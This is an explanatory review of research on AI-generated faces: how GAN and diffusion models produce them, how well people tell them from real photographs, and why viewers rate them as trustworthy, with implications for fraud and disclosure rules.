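# Why People Trust AI-Generated Faces, and What Follows for Fraud, Influence Operations and Disclosure Rules

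## What AI-generated faces are and how reactions to them are measured

An AI-generated face is a photorealistic image of a person who does not exist. It is made by a generative model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a large collection of photographs and produces new pictures like them. Such faces are easy to obtain. The website This Person Does Not Exist shows a new one each time a visitor reloads the page. Before the 2020 US elections, a 17-year-old student used a picture of a middle-aged man from that site to create a Twitter account for a fictitious congressional candidate, and Twitter verified the account. Nightingale and Farid (2022) tell this story in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* to explain why they tested such pictures on ordinary viewers.

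In one study, participants could hardly tell AI-generated faces from real ones, and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. Many researchers have since run similar experiments. The results matter for fraud and political manipulation, where a stranger's profile picture may be the first thing a target sees. The strength of the evidence depends on which images participants saw and what they were asked.

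### Invented, retouched and copied faces

Researchers and journalists use "AI-generated", "synthetic" and "deepfake" loosely, for pictures that relate to real people in different ways. A wholly invented face depicts no real person. A retouched portrait shows a real person, but software has improved the skin, teeth or lighting. A likeness deepfake imitates a particular real person's face, often in a scene that never took place.

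Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, used both invented and retouched faces in one hiring experiment with 570 US adults. Some participants saw job candidates with unaltered photographs, others saw the same photographs after retouching, and others saw faces from text-to-image systems. The retouching smoothed and brightened the skin about as much as the one-tap filter in the photo app Facetune, but did not change face shape or eye size. The text-to-image pictures did not show real people, since the model had generated everything from age and skin tone to expression.

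Titles do not always make the distinction clear. *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* used AI-enhanced portraits of real dental patients, so its finding that 63.2% of participants thought the images were real applies to retouched portraits. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) use "deepfakes" for any synthetic faces and voices, including faces that copy no one. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied likenesses of people the viewers already knew.

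A suspicious viewer can compare a likeness deepfake with other pictures of the person, or ask the person about it. An invented face depicts no real person, so viewers can't check it in these ways, and there is no one to complain that their face was stolen. From here on, "AI-generated face" means a wholly invented face unless the text says otherwise.

### How a GAN makes a face

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image and estimates the probability that it is a real photograph. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, an algorithm adjusts the discriminator to score a batch of real images higher and a batch of generated ones lower. In the second, it adjusts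 the generator so that its images score higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, whose competition drives both to improve.

In symbols, training looks for

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real photograph, z is the list of random numbers, G(z) is the generated image, D is the discriminator's probability and E stands for an average. Changes to the discriminator push the total up and changes to the generator push it down. With networks of unlimited capacity the process would end when generated images had the same statistical distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator would then return ½ for every image. Actual networks only approach this.

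The contest belongs to training. Afterwards the generator works alone, and a new face takes a single pass through it.

Many of the faces in the experiments come from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, successors to a generator that Karras, Laine and Aila developed at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). The generator starts with 512 random numbers, which a small network converts into 512 others that serve as settings for the face. A larger network uses these settings at every stage as it builds the picture up from a grid of 4 by 4 points to one of 1,024 by 1,024. The settings control pose, face shape and general hair style at the coarsest stages, smaller features such as whether the eyes are open at the middle stages, and mainly colour and texture at the finest. Separate random noise determines where individual hairs,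 freckles and pores go. Karras and colleagues trained the system on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Experimenters often take their real faces from the same collection.

A user of this generator can trade variety for quality. Unusual faces are rare in the training photographs, and the generator tends to render them badly. The "truncation trick" therefore moves the settings w of each face towards the average settings w̄:

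w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing. Lowering it produces fewer botched images and moves the faces closer to the average, until at 0 every output is the same average face. Karras and colleagues used 0.7 at the coarse and middle stages for their sample pictures.

### How a diffusion model makes a face

Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, which produce images from a written description, rest on diffusion models. Training begins by spoiling photographs. Software adds a little random noise to a picture, then a little more, until only noise remains. If x₀ is the photograph and ε the noise, the picture at step t is

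x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. A neural network receives the spoiled picture and the step number and estimates the noise, and training shrinks the error in that estimate. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) credits the narrowness of this task, which is only ever to predict noise, for the stability of the training.

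To make a new face, the program works in reverse. It starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of what the network identifies as noise until a clean picture is left. Along the way, the network uses the user's prompt to steer the result towards a picture that fits the words. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different person each time.

A visitor to a GAN website has to reload until a suitable face appears, whereas the user of a diffusion model can describe the face they want in a prompt. Alvero and colleagues used such prompts on a large scale, specifying a demographic group, a sex and an occupation and asking for a full view of the face. The two methods may also differ in the range of faces they produce. According to Ivory and Nightingale, in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, diffusion models often show greater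 diversity, while GANs are more prone to a narrow range, partly because of truncation. Results obtained with StyleGAN2 faces therefore need retesting before anyone applies them to faces from a diffusion model.

### Why the faces in circulation are better than average

Both kinds of generator are inconsistent. One attempt may produce a flawless portrait and the next a face with a smeared earring or a tooth in the middle of the mouth, so people who want a convincing picture discard the flawed ones.

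Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measured the effect of this selection. They made more than 3,000 images of people with three diffusion tools and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. They later took 39 of those, ran each prompt again at least 11 times, and kept all 482 results. Online participants found the selected images harder to identify as AI than 84% of the unselected ones. The selected image was more convincing than the average new image from the same prompt in 35 of the 39 cases, but more convincing than the best one in only 18, so running a good prompt about a dozen more times often produced an image at least as convincing as the researchers' choice. The images included full-length figures and groups as well as portraits, so the 84% is not specific to faces.

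Most experimenters screen their faces too. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) defend this in *AI Hyperrealism*, arguing that real users also discard faces with obvious flaws, so screened faces resemble the ones people see online. That is a good reason to remove flawed faces, but not to select the most lifelike ones, which biases an experiment towards finding that AI faces look real. Miller and colleagues say Tucciarelli and colleagues (2022) selected faces this way. The argument for screening also fits some misuses better than others. Someone who needs one portrait for a long fraud can choose it carefully, while an operator who fills thousands of accounts automatically may not look at the pictures at all.

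The date of a study also matters. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes detection as a changing problem and presents its results as a snapshot of the models available in July 2025.

### What participants are asked to do

In the most common task, a participant sees one face and decides whether it is real or AI-generated. Nightingale and Farid showed each participant 128 faces this way, from a pool of 400 real and 400 generated ones. Viewing time varies between studies. Miller and colleagues left each face on the screen until the participant answered, while Ivory and colleagues removed it after 2.75 seconds. Kamali and colleagues found that accuracy rises with viewing time.

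Another task presents two faces side by side, one real and one AI-generated, and asks which is the fake. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran both tasks with faces from the same generator, and matched the two faces in each pair for apparent gender and ethnicity. The pair task prevents a general tendency to believe that faces are real from affecting the answers, because one of the two must be fake. At most, participants may favor the left or right side of the screen. But in daily life, people seldom have a real face for comparison. The label "2AFC", for two-alternative forced choice, doesn't reliably identify the task, because Gray and colleagues reserve it for pairs while Miller and colleagues apply it to single faces with two possible answers.

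In the remaining task, participants rate how trustworthy a face looks, usually from 1 to 7, without any mention of fakes. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* describes an experiment in which 223 people each rated 128 faces from "very untrustworthy" to "very trustworthy". The researchers then compared the average ratings for generated and real faces. Accuracy can't be computed because the ratings have no right answer. They record first impressions and don't show whether the rater would lend the person money. A viewer may also recognise a face as artificial and still think it looks trustworthy.

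### Sensitivity and response bias

The percentage of correct answers is a poor summary of performance on the single-face task. If half the faces are real, a participant who calls every face real scores 50% without distinguishing any of them. Researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, one for how well participants distinguish AI faces from real ones and one for their general tendency to give one answer over the other.

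The theory assumes that each face gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of artificiality. The impressions from AI faces and from real faces form two overlapping bell curves. The viewer answers "AI" when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias (c, for "criterion") is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

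Let a hit be an AI face that the viewer calls AI, and a false alarm a real face that the viewer calls AI. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose that viewers see 100 AI faces and 100 real ones and answer as follows.

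| | Called AI | Called real |
|---|---|---|
| 100 AI faces | 34 | 66 |
| 100 real faces | 49 | 51 |

The hit rate of 0.34 gives a z of about −0.41, and the false-alarm rate of 0.49 gives a z of about −0.03. Subtracting the second z from the first gives a d′ of −0.39, using unrounded values. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing its sign gives a c of 0.22.

The negative d′ means that the viewers responded to some difference between the two sets but judged the AI faces to be the more real. A d′ of zero would mean that they could not tell the sets apart. The effect is moderate. A viewer with this d′ and no bias would get about 42% of the answers right, against 50% for guessing. The positive c means that the viewers were biased towards answering "real". In the table, they called 117 of the 200 faces real, when only 100 were.

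The invented figures are based on those of Miller and colleagues, whose participants judged 65.9% of AI faces and 51.1% of real faces to be human. They calculated d′ for each participant and reported a mean of −0.49. Because z is nonlinear, that mean differs from the d′ calculated from the pooled percentages.

The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit, and laboratories define this differently. Gray and colleagues define a hit as above, so a positive c in their results means a lean towards "real". Ivory and colleagues count calling a real face real as a hit, so a positive c in theirs means a lean towards "synthetic". Under this second definition, the example has a hit rate of 0.51 and a false-alarm rate of 0.66. The d′ is still −0.39, but c becomes −0.22. Comparing the two values of c without converting one would make identical viewers appear to lean in opposite directions.

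For the pair task the usual formula is d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct), and c in the sense used here does not exist.

### The truth default

The tendency to judge faces "real" probably comes from everyday life. Truth-default theory, which Ivory and colleagues apply to faces, holds that people assume what they meet is genuine until something arouses suspicion. This assumption saves effort and is usually right. Someone scrolling past a profile picture does not normally ask whether the person in it exists.

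In a detection experiment, participants must decide a hundred times whether a face is real or AI-generated. Miller and colleagues told participants beforehand that some of the faces were pictures "of people who do not exist in the real world", and Ivory and colleagues first showed theirs labelled examples of both kinds. Such instructions give participants a reason to be suspicious, so they may look harder and call more faces fake than they would outside the experiment. The results of Gray and colleagues show how easily the threshold for calling a face fake shifts. Their untrained participants leaned towards "real", with an average c between 0.32 and 0.38 in each group. Other participants first spent about five minutes on examples of flawed AI faces and practice with feedback, and their average c was close to zero.

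The untrained groups knew that some of the faces were fake but still leaned towards answering "real". This suggests that people have a strong tendency to assume faces are real, and that laboratory tests understate it. But laboratory tests also remove cues that might make people suspicious in ordinary life, such as an odd message or an account with no history. Experiments that never mention fakes come closer to an unprompted encounter. Participants who rate trustworthiness are not told to look for fakes, and Alvero and colleagues asked theirs to assess job candidates without asking whether the pictures were real.

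## How well people tell AI-generated faces from real ones

Researchers in this field usually compare their results with the first experiment in Nightingale and Farid's 2022 paper. Nightingale and Farid used StyleGAN2 to generate 400 faces, with equal numbers of women and men and of Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. For each one, they used software to find the most similar real faces in the FFHQ photographs, then picked a match by hand, avoiding pictures whose background might give the answer away. The 315 participants, recruited through the online job market Mechanical Turk, saw a few examples of each kind beforehand and had no time limit. They were right 48.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their d′, a measure of the ability to tell the two kinds apart on which 0 is chance, was −0.09, and they had no bias towards either answer.

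That average combines very different results for White faces and for the rest. Miller and colleagues split the same answers by the race of the face. Participants had judged 69.5% of the White AI faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White real ones, giving a d′ of −0.59. For the other three groups combined, they had judged 50.5% of the AI faces and 51.3% of the real ones to be human, a difference well within chance. Participants therefore got about 41% of the White faces right and about 50% of the rest. Since a quarter of the faces were White, the overall score comes to 48%.

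Miller and colleagues call the result for White faces AI hyperrealism, meaning that viewers judge some AI-generated faces human more often than photographs of real people. They attribute it to StyleGAN2's training photographs. About 69% of these showed White people, so the model may reproduce typical White faces especially well. Screening cannot explain why only White faces showed the effect, because Nightingale and Farid removed visibly flawed faces by the same standard in all four groups. The viewers' race also explains the effect poorly, because the gap did not differ significantly between White participants, who were about 73% of the total, and the others.

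Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White US residents. Each participant judged 50 AI and 50 real faces of one gender. They again judged AI faces to be human more often than real ones, 65.9% of the time compared with 51.1%. Four of the five faces most often judged human were AI-generated, and four of the five most often judged artificial were photographs of real people, including a man whom 90% of viewers thought was AI-generated. The most accurate participant classified 80% of the faces correctly.

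The second sample shows that the effect is not peculiar to one group of viewers. It provides less evidence about StyleGAN2 faces in general, because both samples judged the same pictures. Other work with this family of generators has produced similar but less dramatic results. Duffy, Auguste and Wisniewski showed 24 real and 24 StyleGAN faces to 400 people across two studies. Accuracy was poor in both, and participants in the second leaned towards calling every picture real.

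### Skilled and motivated viewers

Most of these participants were ordinary internet users paid a small fee, and more skilled or more motivated people might do better. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) tested 36 super-recognisers, people who score far above normal on face recognition tests, and 89 motivated controls whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. Both groups judged 200 White faces, half real and half AI-generated, with the two halves matched for gender, posture and expression.

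Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that the controls got 50.7% right and the super-recognisers 57.3%. Dunn and colleagues also report that super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15%. If that figure means percentage points, as their 7% advantage over the controls evidently does, the typical sample scored about 42%. Miller and colleagues' participants scored almost the same, 43%, based on the percentages above. Motivation and good face recognition seem to raise accuracy from below chance to chance, and exceptional face recognition seems to add a few more points.

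The researchers also pooled individual answers by computer. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy significantly, but pooling the answers of controls did not help. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that most people share, so the controls' failure to improve suggests that they either had no useful information to combine or were misled by the same faces.

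However, Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that some of the controls outscored some of the super-recognisers.

### Results with newer generators

Three experiments with more recent image generators gave very different results from one another.

Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT 96 of Nightingale and Farid's real photographs, one at a time, and asked for a new, fictional person with the same gender, ethnicity, background and lighting. ChatGPT passed its instructions to the diffusion model DALL·E, which generated the faces. The researchers then adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each face to match the original photograph more closely. Each of the 110 participants saw 96 pictures, but never both a photograph and the face based on it. They got 43% right, with a d′ of −0.50, so a diffusion model can also produce faces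 that viewers find more convincing than photographs.

The set contained equal numbers of faces from the same four ethnic groups, so White faces alone cannot account for the result. Participants called 58% of the real photographs real, which implies that they called about 72% of the AI faces real. Even if they called every White AI face real, they would also need to have called about 63% of the other AI faces real to reach that average.

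Ivory and colleagues found the opposite pattern with 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, another diffusion model, and 20 real faces from Nightingale and Farid's set. Their 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, got 65.5% right. They judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the AI faces to be real. The average d′ was 0.85, and only 13% of participants scored at or below chance.

Sunwhi Kim and Sunyul Kim report the highest scores in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people took their online test of ten real and ten AI-generated portraits. Half of the AI portraits came from ChatGPT-4o's built-in image generator and half from Google's Imagen 3. The average score was 85.2% and the median 90%. Participants recognised about 85% of the AI portraits and 86% of the real ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.

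The table sets these results side by side. Where the researchers published only some of the percentages, the others follow from them by arithmetic.

| Study | AI faces | Participants | AI faces they called real | Real faces they called real | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, White faces | StyleGAN2 | 315 | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41% |
| Nightingale and Farid, other faces | StyleGAN2 | the same 315 | 50.5% | 51.3% | 50% |
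| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White | 124 | 65.9% | 51.1% | 43% |
| Dunn and colleagues | White, screened for flaws | 89 controls | – | – | 50.7% |
| Dunn and colleagues | the same faces | 36 super-recognisers | – | – | 57.3% |
| Kramer and colleagues | DALL·E | 110 | 72% | 58% | 43% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 43% | 74% | 65.5% |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 15% | 86% | 85.2% |

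### Why the scores differ so much

The generator is an obvious possible explanation for the range of scores. Kim and Kim measured its effect directly by showing every participant portraits from both Imagen 3 and ChatGPT-4o. Phone users recognised 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits but only 80% of those from ChatGPT-4o, and the gap was similar for computer users. A difference of eight or nine points is substantial, but the scores in the table span more than forty points. The broad type of generator does not explain the range either, since DALL·E and Firefly are both diffusion models and viewers did far worse with one than with the other.

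The preparation of the pictures probably matters as much. Kramer and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's images were uniformly high in quality, whereas the real photographs varied in lighting and sharpness. Viewers could use that difference to tell the two apart without noticing anything odd about a face, so the researchers edited the AI images to remove it. Ivory and colleagues matched their two sets for gender and ethnicity. Kim and Kim asked each generator to recreate a particular photograph, but they describe no later adjustment of colour or sharpness. Their timing data suggest that many of their AI portraits had something conspicuous about them, since phone users who answered correctly were about half a second faster on AI portraits than on real ones. *AI Hyperrealism* mentions an earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI and real faces became indistinguishable once the researchers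 removed the background.

Screening out flawed images also makes AI-generated faces harder to detect. Miller and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues used faces without visible flaws, but Kim and Kim describe making one portrait per prompt and do not mention discarding weak ones. Given Kamali and colleagues' findings on selection, high scores on unselected portraits probably overstate how well people would do on carefully chosen ones.

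The race of the faces affects how well people detect StyleGAN2 images, but it cannot explain the high scores. Taking the White faces out of Nightingale and Farid's data raises accuracy only from 48% to 50%. Ivory and colleagues suggest that hyperrealism may appear only when AI faces resemble the faces a viewer knows best. Miller and colleagues showed White faces to White viewers. In Ivory and colleagues' study, more than half of the participants were Black, and the pictures showed Black, East Asian, South Asian and White people. The suggestion is reasonable, but White and non-White participants had similar results in the 2022 data, which is evidence against it.

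Viewing conditions had smaller effects. Ivory and colleagues' participants saw each face for less than three seconds, yet far outscored Miller and colleagues' participants, who could look as long as they liked. A better screen should help when people judge the same set of pictures. In Kim and Kim's test, people on computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people on phones, but participants chose their own devices, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. Miller and colleagues and Kramer and colleagues excluded phone users, although people see many profile pictures on phones, often as thumbnails.

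Age affected accuracy more than the device did. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. On computers it fell by 0.23 points per year, or about 9 points over the same span. Women in their sixties scored 16 points below men their age on phones. There was no such gap on computers, but few older people had used one. Ivory and colleagues tested nobody over 30, so their average probably overstates the accuracy of the population as a whole.

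Recruitment may have further raised the scores in Kim and Kim's study. People found the test through online communities and friends, and received a score and a playful title, which would attract those who enjoy such challenges. Participants also first practised on four faces and learned whether they had judged each correctly. Ivory and colleagues also gave labelled examples and brief practice. But examples alone do not guarantee a good score, since Nightingale and Farid's participants saw some too.

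The experiments varied several of these differences at once, so it is not known how much each one contributed to the result. A fair comparison would show the same viewers faces from many generators, all screened the same way and matched the same way for colour, sharpness and background. Until someone does this, 43% and 85% are best read as results for particular sets of pictures.

### What response bias changes

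Response bias has little effect on the overall score when half the faces are real. A viewer with a d′ of 0.85 and no bias would get 66% or 67% right, and Ivory and colleagues' participants got 65.5% despite leaning towards answering "real". The bias mainly affects which mistakes people make. Those participants judged 43% of the AI faces to be real and 26% of the real faces to be AI-generated.

In Kramer and colleagues' experiment the lean towards "real" was stronger, with a c of 0.51, and participants recognised only about 28% of the AI faces. The estimated chance of recognising an AI face was lower still, at 20%, in a statistical model that allowed for differences among viewers and among pictures. The design may have contributed to the lean, because participants knew that a few obviously computer-generated pictures had been included to check their attention. Some may have concluded that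 an AI image would look grotesque, and so judged the subtler ones real. But Duffy and colleagues also found a lean towards "real", as did Gray and colleagues in their untrained groups, so the lean does not depend on this feature of the design.

A test with equal numbers of real and AI-generated faces also makes detection look more useful than it would be where AI faces are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 profile pictures are AI-generated, and viewers judge them as accurately as Ivory and colleagues' participants did. They would catch 57 of the 100, but they would also mistake about 2,600 pictures of real people for AI-generated ones. Only about 2% of the pictures they called AI-generated would actually be AI-generated. With Kim and Kim's higher scores, the figure would still be only about 6%. Outside a laboratory, people would presumably demand stronger evidence before calling a face AI-generated,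 so they would misjudge fewer real faces but miss more of the AI ones.

### When the viewer knows the face

The findings so far concern strangers' faces. AI images of familiar people might be easier to identify, because viewers can compare them with a remembered face. Kramer and colleagues tested this with likenesses of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, which ChatGPT made by redrawing a photograph of each person in a different pose. Each picture appeared with the person's name, and 115 participants judged whether it was real, then rated how well they already knew the face.

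In a study by Kramer and colleagues, participants who tried to tell real photographs of celebrities from AI-generated images got 52% right, which was no better than chance. Knowing the celebrity helped them accept real photographs but not reject fakes. According to the researchers' model, the chance of recognising a real photograph rose from 59% for the least familiar celebrities to 79% for the most familiar, while the chance of recognising an AI image went from 34% to 29%. The researchers suggest that people who know a face well have seen it vary in many ways, and so tolerate small departures from its usual appearance.

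Reference photographs helped more. In the next experiment, 127 participants saw the picture they had to judge between two photographs of the same celebrity labelled as real. Accuracy rose to 58%, mainly because people recognised more of the AI images. The researchers then removed the labels and asked another 120 people which of three pictures, if any, was AI-generated. When a set contained an AI image, participants picked it out 33% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers' model estimated this rate at 26%, practically the same as guessing.

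These results are relevant to invented faces because they show that even favourable conditions help people only a little. Someone who receives a message from an invented stranger has neither aid, and any further photographs are likely to come from the same sender.

### Stable differences between people

Several findings suggest that people aren't all guessing, even though their average accuracy is near 50%. Kramer and colleagues compared the scores for each of their 96 real photographs with the scores Nightingale and Farid's participants gave the same pictures. The correlation was 0.66, so different groups of people tended to find the same photographs convincing or suspicious. Viewers evidently respond to something in the pictures, even when it leads them to the wrong answer.

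Some people are also consistently better at this than others. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, built a test to measure these differences. In each of 75 trials, participants saw a real face and a StyleGAN face side by side for 1.5 seconds and tried to pick the real one. The researchers chose pairs of varied difficulty that separated good performers from poor ones, so the average score doesn't show how well people do in general. One hundred people took the test again a week later, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.70. If everyone had been guessing, the correlation would have been near zero.

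Experience with AI tools did not predict the scores. Face recognition ability predicted them weakly (correlation 0.20), as did the ability to tell apart unfamiliar objects (0.22). When Chow and colleagues entered both abilities into one statistical model, only object recognition remained a significant predictor. Dunn and colleagues found that better face recognisers were better at the task, but face and object recognition overlap, and comparing super-recognisers with controls cannot show which ability explains the difference.

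People who are good at spotting AI-generated faces do not seem to be similarly good at spotting AI-generated voices. Ivory and colleagues' participants also judged recordings of real speakers and AI clones of real voices. They got 54% right, with a d′ of 0.20. Their scores on faces explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores on voices, and the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance.

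### Whether confidence is a guide

People who misjudge a face are probably less likely to check further before sending money or accepting a contact if they feel certain. Miller and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence after every face, and found that people who made more errors on AI faces were more confident about them (a correlation of 0.39). In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants were more confident after correct answers about faces than after wrong ones (3.83 versus 3.51 on a five-point scale).

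The two findings partly measure different things. The correlation shows whether more confident people are more accurate than less confident people, while Ivory and colleagues compared how confident each person was when right and when wrong. Both patterns can hold at once, since a person who is overconfident in general may still be a little more confident when right.

Response bias may also partly explain the correlation in Miller and colleagues' data. More confident participants made more errors on AI faces but fewer on real ones, with a correlation of −0.24 between confidence and errors on real faces. This pattern would appear if people who readily answer "human" also tend to be more confident. They would miss many AI faces without necessarily being worse at telling the two kinds apart.

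The two teams' results still disagree when confidence is compared within individuals. Miller and colleagues also calculated meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones, whatever their general level of confidence. It was negative for 59% of participants, who tended to be surer when they were wrong. Ivory and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means no insight, and the average for faces was 0.59, which indicates modest but reliable insight.

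The pictures themselves offer a simple way to reconcile these results. Confidence should grow with the distance between an impression and the viewer's threshold for answering "AI", because a strong impression feels more certain than a weak one. Whether a strong impression is correct depends on the sign of d′. For an unbiased viewer who sees equal numbers of AI and real faces,

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^(d′ · x))

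where x is the distance of the impression from the threshold in standard deviations. With Ivory and colleagues' average d′ of 0.85, an impression 0.1 from the threshold leads to an error 48% of the time, and one 1.5 away only 22% of the time. With Miller and colleagues' d′ of −0.49, the same distances give error rates of 51% and 68%. The second viewer is most often wrong when most certain, although the mental process is the same in both cases.

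Several results fit this account. In Miller and colleagues' data, d′ and meta-d′ had a correlation of 0.48, and the two had the same sign for about 69% of participants. Dunn and colleagues' controls scored at chance, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The super-recognisers scored above chance and were more often right when they felt sure. In Kim and Kim's test, where most people did well, those who rated themselves better at detecting AI images scored higher. The correlation was 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers, and the relationship remained after the researchers allowed for age.

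Other results fit less well. Chow and colleagues found practically no relationship between test scores and confidence (a correlation of 0.08), but they measured confidence with a single general question about recognising AI-generated content, which they acknowledge is crude. The result of Ivory and colleagues' voice task is harder to explain. Participants did slightly better than chance and were slightly more confident on average when they were right, yet their AUROC was 0.48, just below the 0.5 that indicates no insight into their own accuracy.

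If the account is broadly correct, confidence is a useful guide mainly for AI faces that people can already recognise, and is misleading for the most convincing ones. Experience with less realistic faces could make this worse. The psychologist Amy Dawel, who worked on both the hyperrealism and the super-recogniser experiments, told Gilbert that many people trust their ability to spot AI faces because they have played with popular tools such as ChatGPT or DALL·E, whose faces are less realistic than those of the best systems. Kramer and colleagues' results suggest that even those tools can fool most viewers when someone prepares the pictures carefully.

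## How much more people trust AI-generated faces, in ratings and in behaviour

People judge a stranger's character from a picture of the face, often within a fraction of a second. If AI-generated faces make a better first impression than photographs, they could help a fraudster even when a careful viewer would recognise them as artificial. Researchers have studied these impressions mainly by asking people to rate faces, and less often by observing their behaviour.

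### Ratings of a face alone

In Nightingale and Farid's *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces* (2022), 223 people each rated the trustworthiness of 128 faces from 1 to 7. The faces came from the same pool as those in the paper's detection experiment. The AI-generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48.

The researchers report this as a 7.7% difference, but the percentage depends on how they numbered the scale. If the same seven answers had been numbered from −3 to 3, the averages would have been 0.82 and 0.48, a difference of 71%. The gap of 0.34 points is easier to interpret. It is about 6% of the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings. It would arise if participants rated one AI face in three one point higher than a comparable photograph and rated the others the same as comparable photographs.

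The gap was small, but it probably appeared in most participants' ratings. Dividing the reported t statistic of 14.6 by the square root of 223 gives 0.98, so the average gap was about as large as the standard deviation of the gaps across participants. If those gaps followed a bell curve, about five in six participants rated the AI faces higher on average.

The gender of the face affected ratings more than whether it was real or AI-generated. Women's faces averaged 4.94 and men's 4.36, a gap of 0.58 points. This cannot explain the advantage of the AI faces, because both sets contained equal numbers of women and men. Smiling does not explain it either. People tend to rate smiling faces as more trustworthy, but Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* reports that 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with only 58.8% of the AI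 faces.

In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, Alexis McGuire and colleagues repeated the comparison, adding 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, to the 400 real and 400 StyleGAN2 faces from the earlier work. According to Ivory and Nightingale, the Firefly set had the same balance of gender and race as the others, and the researchers screened the images for obvious signs of AI. Each participant rated 96 faces on the same seven-point scale. The average ratings were 4.03 for real faces, 4.36 for StyleGAN2 faces and 4.70 for Firefly faces, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

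The gap between GAN and real faces was 0.33 points, almost the same as in the first experiment. The raters were new, but the pictures came from the same pool, so the agreement is weak evidence about other generated faces or other photographs. Raters also scored both sets about 0.45 points lower than before, perhaps because they were less generous or because the diffusion faces made the others look worse by comparison.

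The diffusion faces had an advantage of 0.67 points, twice that of the GAN faces. They all came from one product, Firefly, which is too little evidence to credit diffusion models in general. The training pictures could account for some of the difference. Firefly was trained on Adobe's stock images and openly licensed pictures, and stock portraits tend to show well-lit, friendly-looking people. StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs from Flickr.

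Ivory and Nightingale note that in research with earlier face generators, people found synthetic faces less trustworthy than real ones.

### Looking real and looking trustworthy

McGuire and colleagues asked another 169 people to judge whether the faces were real or AI-generated. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, and they found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. The diffusion faces nevertheless earned more trust, which is the opposite of what we would expect if faces earned trust by looking real. McGuire concludes that judgments of realism and of trustworthiness may depend on "two different psychological mechanisms".

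The reversal shows that the two judgments can diverge, but a single feature could cause this by affecting them in opposite ways. Flawless skin, for example, might make a person look kind and a picture look fake. Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, found a pattern of this sort in a detection experiment with 50 GAN faces and 50 photographs. Viewers were less likely to think a face was real if other raters had found it attractive, but those raters' judgments of its trustworthiness made no significant difference.

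In McGuire and colleagues' experiment, different people rated trustworthiness and judged realism, and those rating trustworthiness had no particular reason to wonder whether the faces were real. Their ratings show that a face can seem trustworthy even though a suspicious viewer might recognise it as artificial, but not that people trust a face after recognising it as artificial.

Work on brain activity also suggests that people can form a good impression of a face without consciously judging how realistic it is. In *Artificial faces*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, participants watched for unrelated visual targets and did not know that some of the faces they saw were AI-generated. The artificial faces still seemed more familiar and more pleasing. Familiarity and liking may encourage trust, but people can like a face without trusting it.

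### The same people, photographed and generated

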